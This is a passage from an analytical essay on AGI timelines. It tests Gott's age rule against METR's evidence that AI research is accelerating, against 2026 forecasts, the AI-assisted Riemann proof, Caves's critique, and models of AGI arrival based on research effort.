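Other evidence supports the same conclusion but gives a lower figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. His calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

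METR's doubling is uncertain. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The public also can't check the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which an outsider would most want to see before ruling out a slowdown.

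The larger question for AGI is what kind of work has sped up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's estimate concerns "well specified tasks". AGI would also have to handle work with no clear right answer, such as calming an angry customer or deciding which product to drop. The likelihood ratio would be modest if progress on such work is much slower, because METR's finding could then easily occur even if AGI is still 20 years away. The ratio would be large if progress on well specified tasks soon carries over to the rest.

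### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project took METR's finding as very strong evidence. Five days after METR published it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

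AI of that kind would meet or exceed the definition of AGI used here if it cost no more than people do. The age rule gives a 1.4 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. To raise that to between 35 and 65 per cent, a forecaster needs evidence that is roughly 38 to 130 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not.

Lifland and his colleagues started from a mathematical model of AI progress, not the age rule, and METR's result was unexpected under that model too. They take the result to mean that AI is now making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4 per cent. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the model's median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler methods,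 such as extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They could not establish why the model had gone wrong, which is a reason to be wary of the February date.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already expected rapid progress, changed his forecast less and was surprised that so many people found METR's report surprising. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also points out that forecasters often talk about different milestones, from automating AI research to AI taking control of the world.

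That is certainly a problem when comparing these forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) forecast when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening this century and, if it does, a median date of 2047. The experts' median date was 2050.

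The AI Futures Project gives an earlier date than the panel for a harder milestone, beating the top experts rather than a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues. The different milestones therefore don't explain the gap. Timing explains some of it, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's study. The rest is disagreement about how quickly AI will go from well-specified tasks to whole occupations.

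Even the panel's forecast gives a much higher probability than the age rule. An 80 per cent chance this century, with half of it before 2047, implies roughly 40 per cent by 2047. The age rule gives AGI a 23 per cent chance by then, although AGI is an easier milestone than the one the panel forecast.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann stated a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. By 2016 it had been open for 157 years, so the age rule gave a 10/167 chance, or 6 per cent, that someone would settle it within ten years. AI Impacts' figure for notable conjectures, a 1/170 chance each year, also comes to about 6 per cent over ten years.

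*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge said that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

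One case like this can't refute the rule. If a forecaster gives many events a 6 per cent chance each, about one in 17 should happen. People also chose the Riemann hypothesis as an example because someone had already proved it. For a fair test, we would need to take a list of famous open problems drawn up in 2016 and count those that mathematicians had solved by 2026. But Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. That does look bad for the rule, because so many solutions in so short a time are hard to attribute to luck.

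The example does illustrate how a new method can change the hazard rate. For the Riemann hypothesis, the rule put this rate at about 0.6 per cent a year in 2016, and slightly lower in 2026. The years of failure were good evidence of how hard the problem was for mathematicians working without AI, but much weaker evidence of how hard it would be for a mathematician with a powerful AI model. Once such models existed, the chance of a proof each year was probably far higher than before, but the rule's estimate kept falling.

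There were some signs of this in the months before the proof. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant points lie where Riemann supposed. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the whole hypothesis but had raised this figure to 67.2 per cent. In October Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), about an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Anyone following these results had reason to raise their estimate, whereas the age rule would have given the same tiny chance in August even if Claude had achieved nothing.

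But following the details didn't guarantee a good forecast. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. That was a reasonable reading of the mathematics, since a better bound on the points doesn't lead directly to a proof. It was still a poor guide to the next three months, because the speed of the AI's improvement mattered more.

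AI's contribution to AI research could raise the hazard rate for AGI in the same way. But a computer can check a proof line by line, so Claude could be useful in mathematics even if most of its ideas were wrong. The comparison is limited because it is much harder to check whether an AI system would run a small firm well for a year.

### The record of detailed forecasts

Defenders of the age rule can reply that people have been making detailed forecasts of AI since the 1950s, and that many have been badly wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third of them put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and current ones looked much like those that had already failed. A forecast of about 20 years is convenient,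 since it is near enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will soon hold the forecaster to it. (The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2047 and 2050 were 21 and 24 years away.)

Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a review for Open Philanthropy, found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973. He thinks people often exaggerate how widespread that optimism was. Still, some leading researchers were very confident. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

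This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it supports the age rule less than it might seem. In 1965, when AI research was nine years old, the rule would have given a 69 per cent chance of AGI by 1985, the date in Simon's notorious forecast, and a median date of 1974, 11 years earlier. The rule's advantage is that the wait it predicts gets longer with each year that passes without AGI, whereas the people in Armstrong and Sotala's collection kept predicting AI in about 20 years.

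Recent detailed forecasts have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, gave many specific numbers for progress from 2025 to 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The scenario had overestimated the speed of progress, though not by much for such an extreme forecast.

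Their dates have also changed a good deal. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August, made little change, and the large shift came in November. Forecasts should move when there is important new evidence, so these changes alone do not prove that the method is unstable. The age rule is steadier only because no evidence about the technology can affect it.

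*AI 2027* expected too much progress, but most other forecasts erred the other way. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored forecasts of the previous 18 months and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but his own forecast of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was still far too low. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he assumed a rate of progress between the old trend and the new one.

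Some forecasts of slow change were right. Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. The lack of an effect is relevant to AGI because software that could do virtually any cognitive task as cheaply as a person should eventually have a very large effect on both.

The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI released a solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

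Counting from 1956, the age rule would have given a median date of about 2093 for the same milestone, and a 3 per cent chance by the end of 2026. That median would have been 67 years too late, compared with 28 years for the researchers' median. The comparison is a little unfair, because it uses a milestone that came early, and the rule would do better on one that AI has yet to reach. But the researchers expected the milestone much too late even though they knew what AI could do in 2024.

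## Whether AI research is being observed at a random moment

Gott's argument for 2096 assumes that anyone who looks at AI research today sees it at a random moment in its history. The physicist Carlton Caves argues that this assumption wouldn't justify the forecast even if it were true, because we know how old the field is. Others doubt the assumption, because people ask about AGI most when it seems close.

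### What knowing the age changes

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves imagines a prisoner in a locked room. His captors tell him that they will start a timer at some point in the next 24 hours, and that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after it starts. They drug him, and he wakes to find the timer ticking. If he can't see the reading, he can reasonably think the timer is as likely to be in its first 15 minutes as in its last 15. If he sees that it reads 20 minutes, the age rule gives him a two in three chance of at least ten more minutes and an even chance of at least 20, even though he has exactly ten left.

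The prisoner woke at a random moment whether or not he can read the timer, but once he can read it, only the reading and the 30-minute limit matter. Caves thinks Gott was in a similar position at the Berlin Wall. If Gott hadn't known when the Wall went up, he could have said there was an even chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, but he couldn't have worked out any dates from this. He needed the Wall's age for that, and once he knew it, the randomness of his visit no longer mattered.

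The forecaster usually has only a prior over the total duration. Suppose that a city's theatres open equal numbers of ten-week and 100-week shows, which look the same to a visitor. A visitor walks into a show at random and learns that it is in its fifth week. By Gott's reasoning, the chance of finding a show in its fifth week is 1/10 for a short show and 1/100 for a long one, so the odds are ten to one that this show is short.

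Caves objects that this ignores how the visitor came to be there. At any moment, ten times as many long shows as short ones are running, so the visitor was ten times as likely to walk into a long one. This cancels the factor of ten in favor of a short show, and the odds are even. Counting gives the same result, because every show that opened in the same week as this one is still running, and half of them are short.

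Learning how long something has lasted therefore rules out any shorter total duration, but leaves the relative odds of the longer ones unchanged. In Gott's calculation, learning that AI research has lasted 70 years favours a total of 100 years over 1,000 by ten to one, whereas in Caves's it favours neither.

Whether AI research is being observed at a random moment makes a large difference to the estimated date. Gott's extra factor has the same effect as the virtual success, which moved the median from about 2221 to about 2087 when the maximum was 1,000 years. To get the age rule without that factor, a forecaster needs a prior proportional to 1/T² instead of 1/T. A forecaster in 1956 would have had to think AGI half as likely to arrive during each doubling of the field's age as during the one before.

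Gott accepts that the factors cancel when the prior comes from data, such as the terms of past presidents, but denies that they cancel when the prior expresses ignorance. He thinks someone with no idea how long a thing lasts should give each doubling of its duration the same probability after taking into account that the thing exists now. Caves's mathematics gives the age rule in that case, so the two disagree only about how to describe ignorance. Caves's description seems more natural for AI, because everyone who makes this forecast knows when the field began and can ask what a sensible person would have expected then.

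The rule also contradicts itself if we apply it to everything. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) points out that the period in which two plays have both been running is as old as the newer play. Similarly, people have been waiting 70 years for AGI and 66 years for a radio signal from another civilisation, so they have been waiting for both for 66 years. The rule gives an even chance that the wait for a signal will last another 66 years, and the same chance that both waits will. These two probabilities can be equal only if there is no chance that AGI arrives within those 66 years and a signal does not. Nobody believes that, so a forecaster needs a reason to apply the rule to one wait and not another.

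### When other knowledge should replace the rule

Caves accepts the age rule for things with no identifiable time scale, but he thinks most of Gott's examples have one. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. If an established journal has a constant 1 in 60 chance of closing each year, its chance of lasting that long is 13 per cent. Caves also tries a compromise, in which the risk falls with age but more slowly than under the rule, and gets about 30 per cent. He doesn't insist on any of these numbers, but he argues that a forecast should reflect the fact that editors, owners and readers change within a generation or a lifetime.

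The 2008 version of *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* adds an example from baseball. The Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series since 1908, so the rule gave an even chance that they would go another 99 years without winning. If each of the 30 teams had the same chance every year, that probability would be only 3.5 per cent. The Cubs next won the World Series in 2016.

A time scale for AGI is harder to find. The best candidate is the time that comparable technologies took. Davidson's list of successes has a median of 75 years, but it leaves out the failures. Caves adds that current information about a thing is usually more useful than either its age or the record of similar things, so he would presumably look first at what AI systems can do.

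### The bet about old dogs

In late 1999 Caves emailed his physics department asking about pet dogs, and filed a notarised list of 24 dogs and their birth dates. Six were over ten years old. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Under the rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 overall, with only an 11 per cent chance of losing money.

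Gott refused the bet. According to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), he considered it biased against his theory, which works for a dog picked at random, and said, "I don't do bets." He later wrote that the youngest and oldest dogs in a sample are "special by definition". He expected his 95 per cent intervals to do well for all 24 dogs together, since only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any chance of outliving their intervals.

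Caves replied that the rule works for a random dog only if nobody knows its age. In a large group of dogs, about half are in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't give any particular dog an even chance of doubling its age. Gott's well-known predictions are all about particular things whose age he knew. A forecaster who knows that a dog is 12 can't ignore its age and treat it as a random dog, because the rule is supposed to use that age. When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died without doubling their ages.

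Caves was right about the dogs, but his bet was safe because 12 is well known to be old for a dog. We don't know whether 70 years is a long time for an attempt to build AGI. Gott told a reporter that his formula may be the best estimate available "in cases where your prior information is weak" (Glanz, 2000, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*). The age rule is therefore more defensible for AGI than for dogs, but only to the extent that we don't know how long such projects take.

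### Gott's tests

Gott has tested his rule on groups of things. On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his article, he used *The New Yorker* to find the 44 plays and musicals then open on and off Broadway. He phoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been running, and then waited for the shows to close. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95 per cent intervals given by Gott's rule.

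He also made forecasts for the 313 heads of state and government who were in power that day. The intervals were right for 94 per cent of them, assuming nobody still in office would stay past the age of 100.

These results fit the rule, but they are weak evidence that it holds for plays or leaders, because the intervals are very wide. When Gott made his forecasts, the musical *Cats* had been running for more than ten years, and his interval for its remaining run was 100 days to 415 years. It closed about seven years later.

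A more serious problem is that the test is too easy to pass. Gott took everything that was running on one day, whatever its age. For such a group, the intervals should be right about 95 per cent of the time even if the rule predicts individual members poorly. Gott calculated that they would be right for 96 per cent of all the people alive that day, although human lifespans don't follow the age rule.

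A better test would sort things by age and check whether the older ones last longer from then on. Gott cites evidence of this kind from Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who studied 2,256 leaders and found that time already in power predicted further time in power better than any other variable they examined. That supports a Lindy effect for leaders, though not necessarily the exact probabilities of the age rule.

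### Right half the time but far from the truth

Ord's result about forecasts spread evenly over a lifetime explains why the rule can do well in these tests and still be a poor guide. Half of the forecasts are too early and half are too late, so they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 50 per cent chance happen half the time. But calibrated forecasts can still be inaccurate, because accuracy depends on how far each forecast is from the truth.

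The table shows four invented people, the age at which each will die, and two forecasts of that age. The first uses the age rule, which doubles the person's present age. The second is 80 for everyone, a forecast that someone who knows roughly how long people live might make.

| Age today | Actual age at death | Age rule's forecast | Error of the age rule | Error of saying 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
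| 10 | 72 | 20 | 52 years too early | 8 years too late |
| 30 | 88 | 60 | 28 years too early | 8 years too early |
| 50 | 76 | 100 | 24 years too late | 4 years too late |
| 70 | 84 | 140 | 56 years too late | 4 years too early |

Both methods predict death too early twice and too late twice, so they are equally well calibrated. But the age rule is off by 40 years on average, while predicting 80 is off by only six. All four deaths fall within Gott's 95 per cent intervals. The interval for the 70-year-old covers deaths from about age 72 to age 2,800.

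The age rule's forecasts are too early for the young and too late for the old, so anyone who can tell whether a person is young or old knows which way the forecast is likely to be wrong. The same is true of AI research. If AGI arrives in 2036, the field is already old at 70, and the forecast of 2096 is 60 years too late. If AGI arrives in 2300, the field is still young, and the forecast is 204 years too early.

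### When people ask about AGI

The rule's overestimates and underestimates balance only if the times at which people ask are spread evenly over the wait. Gott says that a wedding guest shouldn't use his formula to forecast how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there to see it begin. With AGI, the danger is that people ask near the end of the wait. A hospice nurse who used the rule to estimate from patients' ages how long they had left would nearly always overestimate, since people enter a hospice when they are close to death.

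Suppose that AGI arrives in 2036 and that the number of people asking about it each year doubles every ten years from 1956. Then 16 times as many people ask in the last 40 years of the wait as in the first 40. About 94 per cent of their median forecasts are too late, compared with half if the same number of people asked each year.

Turchin, who applied Gott's method to AI in *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, conceded that his moment of observation was "not really random". One reason he gave was that he couldn't have applied the method before it became known. Gott published it in 1993, when AI research was 37 years old. If AGI arrives in 2036, the method's median estimate was too early from 1993 until 1996 and will have been too late for the 40 years after that.

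However, people also ask about AGI when it only seems near, as it did to many in the field's optimistic early years. The rule's median dates from that time were all too early. If interest rises and falls several times before AGI arrives, the bias towards late forecasts is smaller than in the example of steady doubling.

A forecaster who thinks today's interest in AI is a sign that AGI is near can count it as evidence. If interest this strong is three times as likely when AGI is less than ten years away than when it is further away, the age rule's chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises from 12.5 to 30 per cent. But people are interested mostly because of what AI systems can now do, so a forecaster who has already raised their forecast because of those capabilities would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

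The argument from an unknown constant rate avoids this problem, because it gives the same answer whenever and for whatever reason someone asks.

### Whether our own time is special

The writer Freddie deBoer draws a much broader conclusion from the idea that our moment is nothing special. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), he argues that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that AI is about to transform civilisation. He assumes that humanity will last 300,000 years, of which 250,000 have passed. A life of 100 years is then only 0.033 per cent of human history (he wrote 0.33 per cent), so it is unlikely to include the most important period. He adds that people naturally overrate the importance of their own time. He accepts that a period could be special, but says that showing this would require extraordinary evidence.

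Gott made a related argument in 1997. If a discovery in our century gave our descendants a billion-year future, nearly all intelligent observers would live after it, and it would be very surprising to find ourselves before it. He wrote that anyone who expects such a discovery should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" This is a form of the doomsday argument, and it counts only against AGI that would lead to a vast future population of observers. Gott also thought it unsurprising that we live in a century of many discoveries, because people make more discoveries when the population is large, which is also when most people live.

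Scott Alexander replied to deBoer that the odds depend on how the events are spread over history (Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*). Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over the years, so deBoer's figure is right for them. Great playwrights are spread over everyone who has ever lived, about 7 per cent of whom are alive today. Inventions are spread over technological and economic progress, and Alexander estimates that about 15 per cent of that progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime. There have been two economic transformations so far, the agricultural and the industrial, so he doubles the 15 per cent to get roughly a 30 per cent chance of another one in a lifetime.

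In his reply, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer objected that progress has slowed since about 1970. Between 1910 and 1960, most American homes got plumbing, electricity and a refrigerator, and the share of babies who died in their first year fell from about 15 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Most changes over the next 50 years were improvements to what people already had. He also said that by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think their times were extraordinary.

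But by deBoer's own account, people in the 1910s would have been right to think so. His point about the slowdown is stronger, because Alexander's estimate assumes that the next lifetime will bring as large a share of progress as the last. If it brings half as much, the chance of a transformation falls to about 15 per cent, which is still about 450 times deBoer's figure.

Gott's rule doesn't support deBoer either. It gives someone with 50 years left to live a 42 per cent chance of seeing the wait for AGI end. This differs so much from deBoer's figure because Gott treats us as random observers of AI research, while deBoer treats us as random observers of all human history. People have been trying to build AGI for only 70 of the past 250,000 years, and deBoer's calculation ignores the fact that we know we live in those 70.

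### What would show that the present is unusual

Alexander points out that strong evidence can quickly overcome a low prior. A baby has about a 0.05 per cent chance of being born in Los Angeles, but anyone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be nearly certain of being there. To reach even odds that the present is a special time, someone who starts from deBoer's corrected figure needs evidence about 3,000 times as likely in a special time as in an ordinary one, while someone who starts from Alexander's 30 per cent needs evidence only a little over twice as likely.

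The economy offers the clearest evidence, because people can agree on the measurements in advance. In February 2026 deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the economy would remain basically normal for three years. He chose economic measures to avoid arguing over terms such as AGI, which he thinks people can redefine as they go (Kling, in *AI and the Economy*). He would lose if, for example, US unemployment were above 18 per cent on 14 February 2029, or if output had grown by more than 35 per cent or shrunk by more than 30. He would also lose if any occupational category had lost half its jobs. zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, sides with him on everything except this last condition, because some categories are so small that they could easily lose half their jobs anyway.

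The economist Bryan Caplan has a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000 (Caplan, *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*). Quadrupling world output in 20 years would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. At these stakes, his side is worth taking for anyone who thinks it has more than a 17 per cent chance of winning.

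These bets may be settled too late to help forecast AGI, because such large economic changes might come only after it arrives. A useful early sign would have to be something that was absent for most of the past 70 years and that we would be unlikely to see unless AGI were close. Being new isn't enough, since Deep Blue's victory at chess was also new in 1997.

AI that speeds up AI research is a better candidate, since it could bring AGI closer. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence of this kind. This finding would seem much less significant if the pace fell back over the next few years while AI was still doing a large share of the research. If the pace keeps rising, it will be hard to argue that 2026 was a random moment in the field's history.

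In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander put the chance of AGI by 2034 at 50 per cent, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The age rule gives about 10 per cent by the end of 2034. To move from 10 to 50 per cent, a forecaster needs evidence that is about nine times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

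## Which starting date and which measure of effort to count

The age rule estimates when AGI will arrive from the age of AI research, so counting the field as older or younger than 70 years changes the estimate. The age depends on which event we treat as the beginning and whether we measure it in years or in work. Years and work give different answers because people did far more AI research in 2026 than in 1956.

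### Earlier and later starts

The table applies the age rule to five starting dates.

| Start of the count | Age at the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 76 | 12% | 2102 |
| 1956 (Dartmouth workshop) | 70 | 12.5% | 2096 |
| 2000 (brain-scale computing becomes affordable) | 26 | 28% | 2052 |
| 2010 (modern deep learning) | 16 | 38% | 2042 |
| 2017 (the transformer) | 9 | 53% | 2035 |

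Davidson suggests choosing a start date such that failures before it tell us little about the chance of success afterwards. By that test, the exact year in the 1950s doesn't matter. One reason to start in 1950, as Turchin does, is that Alan Turing published his famous paper on thinking machines that year, but hardly anyone was trying to build one yet.

Much earlier dates are harder to defend. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, and counting from then gives a median of 2402. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate parts of their work, gives a median of about 9050 if every year counts equally. But technology changed very slowly in ancient times, so success was much less likely in each of those years. When Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period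 from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years. Adding the 70 years since 1956 gives medians between 2235 and 2316.

The case for starting in 2000 is that AGI may have been impossible before then, however good researchers' ideas were. Davidson estimates that $1 billion could first buy a machine with as much computing power as a human brain in roughly that year. In 2015, Turchin had considered the same starting date but thought the reasoning somewhat circular, because nobody knows in advance how much computing power AGI needs.

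Starting the count in 2010 or 2017 has a similar justification. Today's AI systems are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data, so decades of failure with hand-written rules may be poor evidence about them. However, a forecaster who chooses 2017 does so because the transformer turned out to work so well, so the choice already reflects evidence from the state of the technology. Raising the estimate again because of what AI systems can do would count that evidence twice.

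Restarting the count also gives absurdly early dates just after a breakthrough. In 2019, counting from the transformer would have given even odds of AGI by 2021. Scott Alexander's list of landmarks on Astral Codex Ten has two later entries, the training of chatbots on human ratings in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Counting from those years now gives median dates of 2030 and 2028. Each new advance would move the estimate closer, even if AGI were still far away.

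For this reason, 1956 remains the best starting date for someone who wants to use only how long AI research has lasted. Someone who can't decide on a date could average the results from several. Equal weight on 1956 and 2017 gives a 33 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The median remaining wait is the square root of 70 × 9 (the years since each date), or about 25 years, which gives 2051.

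The start matters much less under Davidson's method, in which the forecaster chooses the probability of success in the first year, called the first-trial probability. If that is 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2017 raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 only from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent, because the 61 extra years of failure are few compared with the 299 imaginary ones the method already includes. If it is 1/50, the chance rises from 7.8 to 15 per cent. But anyone who starts in 2017 because the transformer looked like the right approach should presumably also choose a higher first-trial probability, which would make the difference larger.

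### Counting research instead of years

A later start ignores the early years. We could instead keep them but give them less weight, since only a handful of people worked on AI in 1956. The Chinese technology company Tencent estimated that by 2017 there were about 200,000.

Let R be the total amount of AI research so far, measured in researcher-years. If each researcher-year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, the age rule applies to research just as it did to time:

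chance that AGI takes more than x further researcher-years = R/(R + x)

This is one half when x equals R, so there are even odds of AGI by the time the total has doubled. If the number of researchers grows exponentially at a rate g, the total grows at the same rate, and after t more years it will be R × e^(gt). Therefore:

chance that AGI takes more than t more years = R/(R × e^(gt)) = e^(−gt)

The median wait is the time the total takes to double, 0.69/g. In Davidson's preferred source, the number of AI papers grew by about 11 per cent a year over the two decades to 2019. If research still grows at that pace, the total doubles every 6.6 years and the median date is 2033, 63 years earlier than the ordinary age rule gives.

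Turchin made this calculation in 2015, in *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*. The number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, and then grew by about 50 per cent every five years until 2010. He assumed a doubling time of five years because of the recent boom in neural networks. This gave a 50 per cent chance of AI by 2020 and a 95 per cent chance by about 2035. (The second date should be about 2037, because a 95 per cent chance requires the total to grow twentyfold, which takes 4.3 doublings.) With the slower growth of 1995 to 2010, the dates would have been about 2024 and 2052.

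The forecast gave even odds of AGI by 2020, so its absence then was not very surprising. The same formula left a 22 per cent chance of no AGI by 2026. The method does worse on the earlier record. The amount of research doubled at least six times between 1965 and 1995, so someone using the method in 1965 would have been at least 98 per cent sure of AGI by 1995. The ordinary age rule would have given 77 per cent. Both figures were too high, but the 98 per cent is much harder to attribute to bad luck.

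While research grows exponentially, continued failure also doesn't lower the method's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in the next year. The hazard rate stays equal to the growth rate, so the method always puts AGI one doubling away. Davidson considers this unreasonable, because even after 1,000 or a million years of such growth without AGI, a forecaster using the method would be as confident about the next year as ever.

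### If research stops growing

A commenter on Turchin's post suggested that the same calculation could instead show that the exponential growth of AI research would probably have stopped by 2035, with or without AGI. Another commenter thought in 2015 that growth was already slowing, because fewer new papers mentioned "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". Someone replied that researchers might be using new names for their work, such as "deep learning". Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21 per cent a year between 2011 and 2018.

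If growth ended, the forecast would change less than the objection suggests. After a long period of growth at 11 per cent a year, the total research done is about ten times the latest year's research. If the number of researchers stayed at today's level, the total would double in about ten years instead of 6.6, and the median would move from 2033 to about 2036. The forecast would change much more if most researchers left the field.

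Another weakness is the assumption that every researcher-year is equally likely to produce AGI. One of Turchin's readers said that the field had many breakthroughs early on because there were easy discoveries to make, and that the growing number of papers since then had been less revolutionary. If so, doubling the amount of research doesn't double the chance of AGI.

### When each doubling counts equally

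Davidson allows for this by assuming that each 1% increase in total research has the same chance of producing AGI. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is then as likely to produce AGI as going from one million to two million.

He bases the choice on a model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones. In the model, A rises at a rate of δ × L × A^φ, where A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects later work. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive and leave only harder problems if it is negative. Jones concluded that φ must be below 1 because, during the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially in many fields while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate.

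When φ is below 1, the level of technology is proportional to total research raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). For example, if φ is one half, technology grows with the square of total research, so 1 per cent more research improves it by about 2 per cent, whether the field is small or large. Davidson adds the assumption that each 1 per cent improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of leading to AGI, which means that each 1 per cent increase in total research also has a constant chance. Turchin's count follows from the same model only if φ is exactly 1, and Davidson knows of no evidence that it is.

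If research grows at a steady rate, its total rises by the same percentage every year, so each year again has the same chance of success. The total has been doubling for 70 years and needs another 70 to double as many times again, so the age rule gives a median of 2096 whether research grows by 4 per cent a year or by 20. Davidson also describes a compromise, in which adding researchers has diminishing returns within a year but not from one year to the next. The number of trials per year then rises by the same amount each year, and the total number of trials grows with the square of the field's age.

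| What has an equal chance of producing AGI | Median date if research grows by 11% a year |
|---|---|
| Each researcher-year | 2033 |
| Each percentage increase in the number of researchers, counted anew every year | 2055 |
| Each percentage increase in total research so far | 2096 |

These three dates come from the same facts about the field and the same age rule. They differ only because they are based on different assumptions about how quickly good ideas become harder to find, which nobody has measured for AGI. Davidson's assumption seems better than Turchin's because it has some support from other fields and doesn't imply that AGI was almost certain by 1995. Oddly, though, the few researcher-years of the 1950s contained several doublings, so they count for as much as the same number of doublings today, which would involve hundreds of thousands of people.

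### Davidson's results for researchers and computation

The pace of growth does affect Davidson's own forecast, because his first-trial probability describes a field that grows at an ordinary pace. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014, so he treats growth of about 4 per cent as one trial. At 11 per cent, AI research gets through about two and a half trials a year. (The shorter version of Davidson's report divides 11 by 4 and gets 3.75, which should be 2.75.)

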